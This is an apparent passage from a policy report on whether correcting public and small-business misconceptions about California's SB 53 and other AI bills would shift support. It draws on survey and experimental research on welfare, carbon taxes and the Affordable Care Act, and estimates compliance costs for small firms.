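Next, the pollster should ask how sure people are of each answer. Josh Pasek, Gaurav Sood and Jon Krosnick did this in surveys about the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health-care law, and found that confident false beliefs were much rarer than wrong answers. Confidence ratings aren't fully reliable, though. In 2023 the political scientist Matthew Graham reported that even people who said they were 100% certain of a falsehood often changed their answer in a later interview.

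Pollsters can check for guessing by interviewing the same people twice, a method that also helped Converse identify people without fixed opinions. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people to judge the statement about chatbots, then asks them again a month later. Three hundred choose "don't know" both times. Of the other 700, 260 are right both times, 200 are wrong both times and 240 switch.

If only guessers switch, and half of them do, there must be 480 guessers. A quarter of these, 120, would be wrong both times by chance. That leaves

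200 − 120 = 80 people,

or 8% of the sample, who really believe that every business using a chatbot must file a report. A single interview would have produced about 320 wrong answers, and a careless headline could have announced that a third of the public misunderstood the law. With a sample of this size, the margin of error on the 8% would be about three points.

The calculation assumes that guessers choose "true" and "false" equally often. The pollster could test this by reversing the statement for a random half of the sample, so that "true" becomes the correct answer. The calculation also assumes that nobody learns about SB 53 between the interviews. Some respondents might look the law up after the first interview, so the pollster should ask whether they did at the end of the second.

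## Whether correcting false beliefs changes support

Suppose a pollster finds that 8% of Californians really believe SB 53 makes every business with a chatbot file a safety report. That error might not reduce support for the law, because some of these people might oppose it for other reasons and others might think filing reports is a good idea.

A false belief changes support for a bill only if people hold it and it affects what they think of the bill. A correction undoes that effect only if people accept it and then revise their opinion. Any of these conditions can fail on its own. A false belief can distort opinion for years because the people who hold it reject every correction. People may also readily accept a new fact without changing their view of a law, because the fact has nothing to do with why they like or dislike it.

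### Facts about welfare, crime and foreign aid

For *Misinformation and the Currency of Democratic Citizenship* (2000), Kuklinski, Quirk and colleagues interviewed 1,160 people in Illinois by telephone to find out how common false beliefs about welfare were and whether hearing the facts changed people's policy views. The study included three randomly assigned groups of about 300. Interviewers told one group six facts, such as the average payment to a family on welfare and welfare's share of the federal budget. A second group took a multiple-choice quiz on the same facts and rated their confidence in each answer. The third group got neither. Everyone then said whether they wanted to cut welfare and limit payments to two years.

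On each question, between two-thirds and 90% of those who took the quiz answered wrong, and most of the wrong answers overstated welfare's size or generosity. The people who were most wrong were often the most confident. Among those who thought 25% of American families were on welfare, 74% felt fairly or very confident, compared with 47% of those who chose the correct figure, 7%.

People with more exaggerated beliefs about welfare tended to want less of it. Yet the group that heard the six facts held much the same policy views as the group that heard nothing. The survey could not show whether the people who heard the facts failed to absorb them or absorbed them without changing their minds.

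Kuklinski and colleagues concluded that people tend to resist facts, but their test was mild. Interviewers put each fact in a question that began "Have you heard that". One of the six facts probably pushed opinion in the opposite direction, because most people had underestimated how many mothers stayed on welfare for more than eight years. With 561 people in the comparison, the study could easily have missed a change of a few percentage points.

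The team then tried a blunter approach on 66 students. They asked what share of the national budget went to welfare and what share the students thought should. The most common guess was 16%, and the true figure was about 1%. About half the students were told the true figure right after answering, and most of them thus learned that the government spent less on welfare than they wanted. These students were more favourable to welfare spending than the others, and the size of their overestimate no longer predicted their views. The sample was very small, and the researchers doubted that the effect would last.

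In survey experiments, Gilens (2001), in *Political Ignorance and Collective Policy Preferences*, also found that single facts, such as the direction of the crime rate or the amount spent on foreign aid, could change people's political judgments. Measures of general political knowledge did not capture this effect. Someone who follows politics closely may still not know whom SB 53 covers, and could change her mind about the bill after finding out.

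A fact seems to have more influence when people can see how it relates to their opinion. Telling a business owner that SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations would be like reading her the six welfare facts. Telling her that she would have no paperwork, just after she has given paperwork as her reason for opposing the law, would be closer to what the students experienced.

People seldom get corrections from a neutral interviewer outside a survey, so Nyhan and Reifler put corrections inside mock news stories that also reported the misleading claim. Some of the corrections backfired in their results, published in 2010. Conservatives who read that Iraq did not have weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe that it did. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,000 people and found almost no backfiring. For corrections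 about an AI bill, having no effect is probably a greater risk than backfiring.

### Carbon taxes that pay most people back

A carbon tax can leave most households better off if the government returns the money in equal payments, because richer people use more fuel. In early 2019, during the "yellow vest" protests that had begun over fuel taxes, the economists Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre described such a policy to about 3,000 people in France. It would have added €0.11 to the price of a litre of petrol and paid every adult €110 a year.

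*Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022) estimates that 70% of households would have gained from the policy, but only 14% of respondents expected to, and 10% approved of it.

To find out whether this pessimism affected support, the economists needed some people to expect a gain for reasons unrelated to their politics. They created versions of the policy that paid only the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of people. Someone just over a third of the way up the income scale might by chance see the version for the bottom 40%, which would pay her, or the one for the bottom 30%, which wouldn't. By comparing such people, Douenne and Fabre estimated that being convinced of a personal gain made people 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax. So people's pessimism helped cause their opposition, even if they also used it as an excuse.

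Changing the belief proved much harder. The economists asked about each household's energy use, calculated whether it would win or lose, and told a random half of the sample the answer. According to Douenne and Fabre (2019), in *Can we reconcile French people with carbon tax*, only 12% of those who would gain but expected to lose were persuaded. If the 50-point effect applied to them, the correction would have raised acceptance in that group by

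0.12 × 50 = 6 points.

In the published article, *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion* (2022), households close to breaking even were 27 percentage points more likely to think they wouldn't lose if they were told they would win than if they were told they would lose. This figure looks more encouraging partly because it includes people who accepted bad news, which respondents did more readily than they accepted good news. Rivers, Woerman and Yassin (2023) reanalysed the data and confirmed the average effect, but were less sure about differences between groups, such as the apparently weaker response of yellow vest supporters.

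Rejecting the good news wasn't necessarily irrational. The economists told people that their calculation was right in five cases out of six. Suppose a commuter sees only a 10% chance that she will gain. If she trusts the stated accuracy, and it is the same for winners and losers, hearing that she will gain should raise her estimate to

(0.10 × 5/6) ÷ (0.10 × 5/6 + 0.90 × 1/6) ≈ 36%.

She should still expect to lose. Anyone can compare a statement about who must file reports under SB 53 with the law, so it leaves less room for this kind of doubt, though a voter might still distrust whoever makes it.

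Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, estimated that a majority of French people would approve of a carbon tax if they had accurate beliefs about its effects on their own finances, the poor and emissions. But new information could convince only a small minority. False beliefs may therefore have determined the majority's opinion of the tax, even though trying to correct them would not have changed the outcome.

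It is hard to know whether corrections about AI bills would meet the same resistance. Opponents of the French tax were the most likely to dismiss good news about it. They may have been protecting an opinion they already held, in which case supporters of a popular AI bill might refuse to believe that it does less than they hoped. But people may just be quicker to believe bad news about any policy, and then supporters would accept that correction easily.

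#### Canada and Switzerland

Canada and Switzerland already had carbon taxes with rebates, so Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022) could tell people about money they were actually receiving. In Saskatchewan, people estimated their household's rebate at 268 Canadian dollars on average, but the true average was 444. The researchers showed a randomly chosen half of 605 respondents in Saskatchewan and Ontario mock-ups of their own tax returns with the correct rebate.

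These people then gave higher estimates of their rebate, so at least some had absorbed the information. Their support for the tax didn't change, and they became less likely to think that the rebate covered what the tax cost them, although about 80% of households got back more than they paid. This shift occurred mostly among supporters of the Conservative Party, which opposed the tax. Perhaps a precise figure made them compare the rebate with costs that they still overestimated, since the mock-up gave no information about costs.

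Swiss residents got their rebate as a small discount on their health insurance, and 85% didn't know about it. The researchers asked a random half of 1,050 respondents to look for the discount in their insurance papers. Support for the existing tax rose by 0.19 on a four-point scale, while support for raising the tax did not measurably change. The Canadian estimate was slightly below zero, but the difference between the two countries could be due to chance. The experiments suggest that telling people about their rebates has little effect on support.

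### What people knew about the Affordable Care Act

The 2010 health-care law is a closer parallel to a frontier AI bill than welfare spending is, because people's false beliefs were about what the law contained. In August 2012, survey researchers asked 1,334 Americans whether each of 18 provisions was in the law and how sure they were. Six were not in the law, including the "death panels" of officials who would supposedly decide who received care.

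In *Americans' Attitudes Toward the Affordable Care Act*, Gross, Stark and colleagues report that 54% of respondents correctly said the law had no death panels, but only 17% were very or extremely sure of it. Nobody answered all 18 questions about the law correctly with that much certainty, and 22% answered none that way. People who knew more about the law liked it more, even when the researchers controlled for party. From this pattern, they projected that support might rise from 32% to 70% if everybody understood all 18 points.

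The 70% figure is a projection from survey answers, not the result of correcting people's beliefs. The Incidental Economist, a health policy blog, warned that such a survey can't show that knowledge changes approval. People who like a law may read more about it or feel surer that it contains the parts they like. The projection is also for a level of knowledge that nobody in the sample had. Only 3% of respondents got even 13 of the 18 questions right with high certainty, so the researchers had to extrapolate well beyond the people they had observed.

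People who learned everything the law did would also have learned about some unpopular provisions. Only 11% were sure that it imposed new fees on health insurers, and 24% favoured such fees. Between 2010 and 2012, the public learned most about the fine for people without insurance. The share who were sure the law included it rose from 22% to 36%, but only 28% favoured it. Support for the law as a whole hardly changed over those two years.

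Nyhan, Reifler and Peter Ubel tested a correction in an experiment published in 2013. People read a news article about Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, who had popularised the claim about death panels. For some readers, the article added that non-partisan experts had found the claim to be false. The correction reduced belief in the panels and strong opposition to the law among people who disliked Palin and among her admirers who knew little about politics. Among her politically knowledgeable admirers, it increased both.

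Correcting a false claim about a law can therefore change support for it, at least briefly. But Palin's most knowledgeable admirers, who reacted badly to the correction, were probably among the people most likely to argue about the law with others.

### Accepting a fact and keeping an opinion

People sometimes accept a correction without changing whom or what they support. Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood found this with fact-checks of two claims Donald Trump made in the 2016 campaign, one about crime and one about jobs. Trump's supporters who saw a fact-check became more accurate about the facts but liked him as much as before.

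Most of Trump's supporters presumably backed him for many reasons, and the crime rate was a minor one. Similarly, an owner who opposes SB 53 because she dislikes regulation from Sacramento may also believe that it covers her. If she learns that it doesn't, she has one less argument against the law, but she still dislikes regulation from Sacramento.

People can also form the belief after the opinion. Someone who already dislikes a bill may assume that it is expensive, just as people who wanted to cut welfare may have assumed that it took a large part of the budget. Kuklinski and colleagues could not tell how much beliefs shaped policy views and how much policy views shaped beliefs. To the extent that the opinion came first, it was not based on the belief, so correcting the belief gives people no reason to change it.

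Other people find a new reason for their position when the old one turns out to be false. A founder who learns that the law exempts her company may start to worry that legislators will extend it to her later, or that her AI supplier will raise its prices.

A factual correction also changes support less than an argument does. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that arguments could move partisans who knew their leader disagreed, but each argument gave people a reason to change their view. Learning that a bill covers only a few companies, by contrast, can please someone who worries about startups or disappoint someone who wants every AI company regulated.

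### What people say about AI rules after a briefing

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation has repeatedly informed people about proposed AI rules before asking what they think. Respondents read a short briefing, rate arguments for and against each proposal, and then make a recommendation. Experts on both sides check that the briefing is accurate and that the arguments are the strongest available.

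The main proposal covered AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as those in hiring or health care. Voice of the People's *Artificial Intelligence* explains that the government or an approved third party would test each new program, and any that failed would not be approved for general use.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports results from March 2024 and August 2025. The 2026 figures come from the national survey in the program's *Common Ground 2026* (2026).

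| Proposal | In favour, March 2024 | In favour, August 2025 | In favour, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before an AI program may make important decisions | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such programs already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Companies disclose to the government, on request, how they trained such programs | 72% | 74% | Not given |
| New federal agency to monitor and regulate AI | Not given | Not given | 80% |
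| International treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs | Not given | Not given | 77% |

In the 2025 survey, 77% to 84% of respondents found each argument for testing convincing, and 59% found even the least persuasive argument against it convincing. Since 79% went on to support the test, at least 38% must have found that opposing argument convincing and backed the test anyway, evidently because they decided the objection wasn't strong enough. This suggests that support for AI rules doesn't collapse as soon as people hear a drawback.

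The surveys provide less evidence on whether correcting false beliefs changes support. The researchers did not publish answers from a comparable group that had skipped the briefing, so nobody can tell how the briefing affected support. Polls without a briefing find similar majorities. In the Carnegie survey, for example, 77% of Californians wanted mandatory safety tests for the most advanced systems. Briefings may therefore make little difference, but the Carnegie question covered different companies and a different kind of harm. Deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, address this problem by questioning people before and after they learn about an issue, often with a comparison group.

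The Maryland researchers also did not ask respondents what they believed about the proposals before the briefing. A respondent's final answer therefore cannot show whether the briefing corrected an error, filled a gap in her knowledge or repeated what she already knew.

Differences in subject matter also limit the comparison. An employer's hiring software is not a frontier model, and rules for it would apply to many ordinary businesses. The proposed treaty on large-scale AI is closer to the frontier bills, but it would bind governments first. The Program for Public Consultation reports that the 2024 survey of 3,610 registered voters also found support for an international agency to regulate large-scale AI projects. For the 2026 series, the programme chose policies that majorities in both parties had favoured in earlier surveys. The high figures that year confirm that the agreement had lasted,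 but they are weak evidence of support for more divisive proposals.

The people who answered may not be typical either. The programme recruited them from online panels that anyone can join, and 7.9% of those invited took part in 2025. Its weights adjust for factors such as party, education and income, but not for willingness to read several pages of policy arguments. Few voters will get such a balanced account of the MONITOR Act, and those who hear about it will probably also hear which politicians support it.

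*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people in Germany. Support for legal requirements for AI was strongly related to respondents' politics and to whether they thought the European Union's planned rules were too strict, too lax or about right. But calling the rules too lax is a judgment, not a factual belief, and people who already want more regulation are likely to make it. To show that a factual belief about the rules affected support, researchers would have to change that belief in a random part of the sample but not in the rest.

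### How far a correction could move a majority

Multiplying the links together gives a rough idea of how much a correction could matter. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 40% of voters wrongly believe that a bill covers small firms that only use AI. Half of them accept a correction, and support among those who accept it rises by 15 percentage points. Total support then rises by

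0.40 × 0.50 × 15 = 3 points.

The inputs vary across the table's rows. The second row uses the 8% from the imagined survey on SB 53, and the fourth uses the French carbon-tax estimates of 12% and 50 points.

| Voters who hold the false belief | Share of them who accept the correction | Rise in support among those who accept it | Rise in total support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 15 points | 3 points |
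| 8% | 50% | 15 points | 0.6 points |
| 40% | 100% | 15 points | 6 points |
| 40% | 12% | 50 points | 2.4 points |
| 40% | 50% | 50 points | 10 points |
| 60% | 75% | 25 points | About 11 points |

If voters oppose the bill by 55% to 45%, the correction in the first row would raise support to 48%, still short of a majority. If the same 20% of voters accepted the correction, support among them would have to rise by more than 25 points for the bill to win a majority. A three-point rise in overall support would be enough only if support started above 47%.

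The California Chamber's poll on SB 1047 found a wider gap, with 28% in favour and 46% against. If 20% of voters again accepted a correction about small startups, each percentage point of voters who switched from opposing the bill to supporting it would narrow the gap by two points. Support would equal opposition once 9% of all voters had switched, which is 45% of those who accepted the correction. If people only moved from opposition to neutral, 90% of those who accepted the correction would have to move.

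The same arithmetic applies to an error that inflates support. Suppose voters favour a bill by 65% to 35%, and 40% of them wrongly believe that it bans deepfakes. If half of that 40% accept the correction and support within that half falls by 15 points, total support drops from 65% to 62%.

Correcting this error would be unlikely to overturn the bill's 65% majority. The people who accept the correction make up 20% of voters. If they had supported the bill at the same rate as everyone else, they would account for 13 points of its support, and 52% of voters would still be in favour if all of them abandoned it. The bill could lose its majority only if the false belief had made these people unusually likely to support it. For example, if 80% of them had been in favour at first, losing them all would reduce support by 16 points, to 49%.

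Voters may also hold both false beliefs, or different voters may hold each one. If one belief lowers support by three points and the other raises it by three, a poll would show the same support as if everyone were fully informed. A fact sheet that corrected only the claim about small firms would then move support away from that level.

These calculations assume that every voter sees the correction. If a campaign reached a quarter of the people who held the false belief, the three-point rise would shrink to 0.75 points, and some of that would probably fade before an election or a vote in the legislature.

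If voters were evenly divided on the bill, researchers would need about 4,400 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting even the full three-point difference. They could question fewer people by asking about the belief first and randomly assigning the correction only among those who hold it. The correction would raise support in that group by 7.5 points on average, so 700 people with the correction and 700 without it would be enough. If 40% of voters hold the belief, as assumed, researchers would have to question about 3,500 voters to find those 1,400, and more if many of the wrong answers were guesses.

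## What small firms believe and whether their fears are mistaken

Nobody knows how many small-business owners wrongly think a frontier AI bill covers them, because surveys of owners have asked about broader worries. Even so, business groups quote those surveys when they ask Congress to override state AI laws. Whether an owner's fear is mistaken depends on which law the owner has in mind and what the firm does with AI.

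### The 65% who worry about state laws

The most quoted figure comes from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2025). In June 2025, Teneo Research surveyed 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees in an online poll. 65% strongly or somewhat agreed that they worried about extra legal and compliance costs from "different state laws on privacy, AI, and technology" outside their home state.

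An owner could agree with the statement without having thought about AI. A shop that ships candles to twenty states, for example, may worry only about those states' privacy laws. The statement also excluded the state where a firm has its headquarters, so companies based in California were not judging California's laws.

The Chamber has used the figure to support different demands. The report's recommendations present it as concern about "multiple out-of-state privacy laws" and use it to support a call for a national privacy law. A web page about the same survey, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *2025 Empowering Small Business Report* (2025), presents it as worry about "a patchwork of state AI laws". That November, Crenshaw and Richards (2025) wrote for the Chamber that 65% of small businesses were concerned about costs from "conflicting AI laws and regulations". The trade publication Retail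 Dive listed all three subjects but opened its story with concern about AI regulation.

The Chamber also stressed that worry had risen by 14 points in a year, from 51% in the 2024 edition of its report, *The Impact of Tech on US Small Business*. That edition surveyed 1,100 firms and drew extra respondents from eight states. But agreement with some unrelated statements rose just as sharply. The shares of firms that said technology helped them get credit, handle supply problems, cope with inflation and deal with staffing each rose by 15 to 19 points, which state legislation can't explain. Teneo probably reached a different mix of firms in 2025, or respondents agreed more readily with statements in general, so part of the 14-point rise may not be a change in opinion.

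In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Empowering Small Business* (2026), published in October, six in ten small firms worried about costs from differing state privacy and AI laws. Worry seems to have eased slightly, by about five points, during the year SB 53 took effect, though this change could have the same causes as the earlier jump.

The 2025 survey also asked firms how prepared they were to comply with some proposed AI rules. The rules would apply to businesses that use AI, not to frontier developers, and would require them to tell customers when they use AI, explain its effects, assess its risks and have people oversee important decisions. The Chamber reported that fewer than one in three firms were well prepared, but this counts only the 31% who felt "very well" prepared. Another 55% felt "fairly well" prepared.

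More than a quarter said they were unsure whether such rules would apply to them. This is the survey's closest measure of whether owners know which laws cover them, but it concerns laws on AI use.

Crenshaw and Richards wrote that a third of firms would scale down their use of AI under rules like these, and another fifth would be less likely to use it at all. In the survey, a third expected AI to become more expensive, and just under 30% said they would use fewer types of AI platform. Respondents could choose several answers, so the fifth who were less likely to use AI may include some of the firms that gave those other answers.

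### What other surveys asked

Other organisations have mostly asked small firms how they use AI and what help they need. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) reports the answers of 1,256 owners who had taken part in the bank's training programme. About half of those using AI had faced problems with data privacy and security, and nearly as many lacked technical expertise or found it hard to choose a tool. The bank asked about one bill, which would have the federal government train small firms to use AI, and 85% supported it.

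Small Business Majority's *Voice of Main Street* (2026) is more useful for judging how much legal worries matter, because owners could choose from a list of concerns. The advocacy group asked 247 owners in its network what concerned them about AI tools from outside companies. 60% chose accuracy, 58% chose privacy, and 31% chose compliance or legal risks. The last figure can't be compared directly with the Chamber's 65%, because Small Business Majority asked about the risks of a tool and the Chamber asked about the cost of many states' laws.

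The same owners did not oppose regulation in general. Two-thirds agreed that the federal government was not doing enough to regulate monopolies. Small Business Majority supported the Affordable Care Act when other business groups fought it, so its network may be friendlier to regulation than most small firms are.

The National Federation of Independent Business, a lobby that usually opposes new regulation, found much less interest in AI. In its *Small Business and Technology* (2025), 24% of 521 small employers used AI for business, 42% were not at all familiar with AI tools for firms like theirs, and 46% did not follow AI developments in their industry. Few in that last group are likely to have followed the drafting of SB 53.

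An independent university project reached conclusions closer to Goldman Sachs's than to the Chamber's. In *Artificial Intelligence and Small Businesses in New Jersey*, Lin, Bacani and colleagues (2026) describe an exploratory study of one county, focusing on firms owned by women and minorities. They concluded that the main challenge was moving from experimenting with AI to using it confidently and responsibly, and they recommended practical guidance, especially for the smallest firms.

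| Survey | Who answered | Share using AI | Findings on AI rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, June 2025 | 3,870 firms with fewer than 250 employees, online | 58% | 65% worried about differing state laws on privacy, AI and technology |
| NFIB, 2025 | 521 small employers | 24% | None reported |
| Goldman Sachs, January–February 2026 | 1,256 participants in its training programme | 76% | 85% supported a bill to fund AI training |
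| Small Business Majority, January–March 2026 | 247 owners in its network | About 60% | 31% concerned about compliance or legal risks of AI tools |
| U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026 | Small firms nationwide | 66% | Six in ten worried about differing state privacy and AI laws |

The share of small firms using AI ranges from 24% to 76% in these surveys. Some of the gap comes from when the surveys were run and how they defined AI use, but the pollsters also reached different kinds of firms. The Chamber's 2025 respondents seem unusually keen on technology, since 37% of them used a cryptocurrency or stablecoin platform. They would have more reason than a typical small firm to care about technology laws. AI use also varies with firm size. The U.S. Chamber Foundation's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI, Most to Boost Productivity* reports that 43% of firms with two to nine employees used AI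 for work tasks in May 2026, compared with 59% of firms with 100 to 249.

State law is not most owners' main complaint about regulation either. The SBA Office of Advocacy (2025), which represents small firms within the federal government, cited a National Small Business Association finding that half of businesses considered federal rules the most burdensome, while just over a quarter chose state rules.

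### Where owners learn about rules

Most owners probably hear about a new law from someone they already deal with. Small Business Majority surveyed 74 owners who had paid tariffs. For help, 47% went to shipping companies, 43% to accountants or bookkeepers, and 30% to local advisers or mentors, while only 16% used the customs agency's website or offices. The sample is small, but far fewer owners used the government's own information than went to people who could explain what the tariffs meant for a particular shipment.

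A software supplier might play the shipping company's role for AI rules. Suppliers already influence what small firms buy. In NFIB's survey, 28% of owners who had recently introduced new technology got the idea from a vendor, compared with 13% from another owner and 13% from an employee.

Owners may have trouble finding someone who meets both of Lupia and McCubbins's conditions, knowledge and shared interests. A bookkeeper probably shares a client's interest in avoiding needless paperwork but may never have heard of SB 53. An AI supplier probably knows the law well but might gain if its customers complained about it.

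Some trade associations that present themselves as speaking for small firms depend on money from large companies. The App Association argued in 2025 that state AI bills could burden small businesses "developing or adopting AI tools", citing the 75% of its members that used generative AI. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of the association's money came from Apple. The Connected Commerce Council, which Google and Amazon have funded, tells owners on its campaign website *AI at Work* that 38 states adopted nearly 100 AI laws in 2025 and that conflicting rules raise their costs. To judge how this affects their business, an owner would need to know which of those laws apply to users of AI and which apply only to developers.

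Associations also take owners to meet politicians. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Small Businesses Take AI Wins to Capitol Hill* (2026) describes an October visit to Congress where members of its Small Business Council asked for one national framework. The participants included the heads of a machine shop, a staffing company and a firm that sells promotional products. The machine shop's co-president had used AI to turn a scanned shipping document into a spreadsheet in about a minute. A builder was developing an AI tool with Johns Hopkins University, but most participants described using AI made by others. None of the owners quoted named a state law that had cost their business money.

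### Mistakes about earlier laws

The Affordable Care Act required employers with the equivalent of at least 50 full-time workers to offer health insurance or risk a penalty. About 96% of American firms were smaller than that. Yet when Gallup polled 603 small-business owners in 2013, 41% said they had held off hiring because of the law, and 19% said they had cut staff.

If Gallup's sample was at all typical, many of these owners ran firms that were exempt from the mandate, but they did not necessarily misunderstand it. Some may have expected their insurance premiums to rise, which could happen to a firm of any size, and others may have been close to the 50-worker threshold. The economist Casey Mulligan later surveyed 745 businesses and estimated that between 28,000 and 50,000 firms nationwide had kept their workforce below 50 because of the mandate, so the law affected employment even at firms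 it did not require to provide insurance.

Many firms made the opposite mistake with Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. They had duties they didn't know about, because the law covers almost any business that handles personal data about people in the European Union, however small. A British government survey released four months before the deadline found that only 38% of businesses had heard of it. A few weeks later, the Federation of Small Businesses found that a third of small firms had not begun to prepare and 8% had finished.

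The two laws cover different numbers of firms, which largely determines whether mistaken owners overlook a duty or imagine one. Suppose a fifth of 1,000 owners misjudge whether a law applies to them. If the law covers 950 of the firms, about 190 owners overlook a duty and 10 imagine one. If it covers only one firm, about 200 owners imagine a duty and at most one owner overlooks a duty.

SB 53 covers so few companies that almost every owner who is wrong about its coverage will think it applies to them when it does not. State laws on AI use cover more small firms, so owners can also make the GDPR mistake of missing a duty they do have. An owner could make both mistakes at once, by worrying about safety reports that SB 53 does not require from their firm while failing to give job applicants a notice that Illinois does require.

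### The case that large firms have recruited small ones

Supporters of frontier AI bills can point out that hardly any small firm trains its own models. In Small Business Majority's survey, 2% of owners said their main AI tools were built in-house. In the Chamber's 2025 survey, 8% of firms using AI, or about 5% of all firms surveyed, relied mostly or entirely on in-house development. Even these firms are very unlikely to have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, which would cost roughly $100 million. A firm that connects a purchased chatbot to its own customer records may well describe the result as built in-house.

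Yet lobbyists have used small firms' worries to argue for freeing AI laboratories from state safety rules. In June 2025, Richards (2025) cited the Chamber's survey to support the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, when the latest share of small firms worried about differing state laws was still 51%. TechInformed's *Fragmented AI and Privacy Rules May Slow Small Business AI Adoption* reports that the Chamber used the survey's 2025 edition the same way in testimony to Congress. U.S. Black Chambers (2025), an association of Black-owned businesses, published a letter supporting the moratorium, citing the cost of California's rules on automated decisions. The moratorium would have blocked SB 53 as well as those rules.

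The July FRONTIER Act's override was narrower, covering only state rules on catastrophic risk, and it shows how far the interests of laboratories and small firms can diverge. The laboratory that trained a model would have had fewer state laws to follow, but a restaurant using hiring software built on that model would still have had to tell job applicants about the software if state law required it.

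The owners who went to Congress were not necessarily deceived. A machine shop that relies on AI may want fewer rules for AI laboratories because it expects that to make its tools cheaper or better. It would be mistaken only if the laboratories' compliance costs had no noticeable effect on the tools it buys.

### Costs that could reach firms outside the thresholds

#### Higher prices and new contract terms

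An AI lab can recover the cost of complying with SB 53 by raising its prices. Suppose a lab with $3 billion in annual revenue spends $30 million a year on compliance and recovers all of it by raising every price by the same percentage. Prices would rise by 1%, and a shop that spends $6,000 a year on AI would pay another $60. The $30 million is hypothetical, but even if compliance cost three times as much, the shop would pay only $180 more. Rules that delay a model's release, as the MONITOR Act's approval requirement could, might hurt customers more because they would have to wait for better tools.

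Laboratories could also pass duties on to their customers through contracts, for example by requiring them to report dangerous incidents. The GDPR shows that this can hurt small firms. It requires companies to sign contracts with suppliers that handle personal data for them that set out the suppliers' duties. Garrett Johnson and two colleagues found that websites used about 15% fewer outside technology suppliers shortly after the regulation took effect, and that the supplier market became more concentrated.

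SB 53 has no equivalent requirement for a laboratory's customers. It also creates no new liability, so laboratories have less to pass on than they would have had under SB 1047. The contract risk is more realistic for a small company that tests models or handles security for a laboratory, because its work may be part of what the laboratory promised in its safety framework.

#### Fewer open models

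The Chamber's warning that SB 1047 would deprive small firms of open models rested mainly on that bill's liability and shutdown provisions. SB 53 has neither, though a large developer's own safety framework could lead it to keep a risky model private. A federal power to block models could have a stronger effect, because officials might want to block an open model before its release, since nobody can recall it once people have downloaded it.

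Losing open models would affect most small firms only indirectly. In the Chamber's survey, 63% of those using AI relied mostly or entirely on tools built by other companies. A firm that pays for a hosted chatbot does not need the chatbot's developer to release the model's weights, although competition from free models may keep the price down. A startup that runs its own modified copy of an open model would lose much more.

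The share of small firms using AI rose from 58% in the Chamber's 2025 figures to 66% in its 2026 figures, which date from after SB 53 took effect. That increase would be unlikely if firms had severely lost access to AI. But use might have grown faster without the law, and firms may have paid slightly more or had fewer open models to choose from. Among firms that use AI, 78% told the Chamber that limiting their access would slow their growth, which is a reason to care about access but not evidence that SB 53 has reduced it.

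Researchers could test SB 53's effect on open models by comparing releases from developers it covers with releases from similar developers it doesn't cover, before and after January 2026. They would have to allow for commercial motives, since a company may stop releasing weights to charge for access.

#### Growing into coverage

A restaurant chain could reach the Affordable Care Act's 50-worker threshold by opening two more restaurants, but ordinary growth won't bring a firm under SB 53. A company with $5 million in revenue that grew by 50% every year would need more than eleven years to reach $500 million. Even then, it would have no duties under the law unless it had also trained a frontier model.

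Startups that train models have better reason to worry. SB 53 counts operations and sets no minimum cost, so falling computing prices could bring smaller companies under it. Suppose 10²⁶ operations cost $100 million today and the price falls by 30% a year. After five years, the same training run would cost

$100 million × 0.7⁵ ≈ $17 million,

which a well-funded startup could afford. It would then have SB 53's lighter duties, such as transparency reports, whereas SB 1047's $100 million floor would have spared it. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend updates, but only the legislature can change them.

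A founder who fears SB 53 for this reason understands the law well. It is less clear whether the law's lighter duties would do the startup much harm. Writing a report on a new model takes staff time that a large laboratory can spare more easily, but the expense is small next to a $17 million training run. An investor might worry more about the heavier duties that a later legislature could add.

#### State laws on AI use

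Laws on AI use are the clearest example of state AI rules that bind small firms directly. Illinois's HB 3773, in force since January 2026, applies to employers with as few as one employee, as the Cicero Institute points out. A twelve-person café in Chicago that uses AI to sort job applications must tell the applicants and make sure the software does not illegally discriminate against them.

The institute is less accurate about Colorado's SB 205, which it says requires yearly impact assessments from "any company" that deploys a high-risk system. As passed in 2024, the law exempted businesses with fewer than 50 full-time employees from those assessments if they did not train the system on their own data and met some other conditions. Exempt businesses still had to tell people when AI played a substantial part in an important decision about them, such as whether to hire them.

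Cost estimates for such laws can also mislead small firms about their exposure. Crenshaw and Richards put the yearly cost of California's new rules on privacy, cybersecurity and automated decisions at nearly $16,000 for a small business, and warned that a coffee shop owner would hesitate to use AI to expand across state lines. In its letter, U.S. Black Chambers gave a first-year cost of $21,874 to $32,810 for the automated-decision rules alone, but noted that the figure dated from before California narrowed the rules.

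But California's privacy law, on which all these rules depend, generally covers a company only if it earns more than about $26 million a year, handles the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or makes half its revenue from selling or sharing that information. Few coffee shops meet any of those tests. The costs may be realistic for a medium-sized online retailer with a large customer list. Such a retailer could have fewer than 250 employees and so count as small in the Chamber's survey.

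Forecasts for the whole economy are less reliable. Crenshaw and Richards cite a projection by the Common Sense Institute, a Colorado research group, that SB 205 would cost the state $7 billion in output by 2030, and estimate that similar rules nationwide could cost the country $53.7 billion. Colorado makes up about 2% of the American economy, so a proportional national loss would be around $350 billion. The Chamber based its national figure on the institute's method, but the two results imply very different effects per business. Both also depend on assumptions about how much the law would reduce productivity, which nobody had yet been able to observe.

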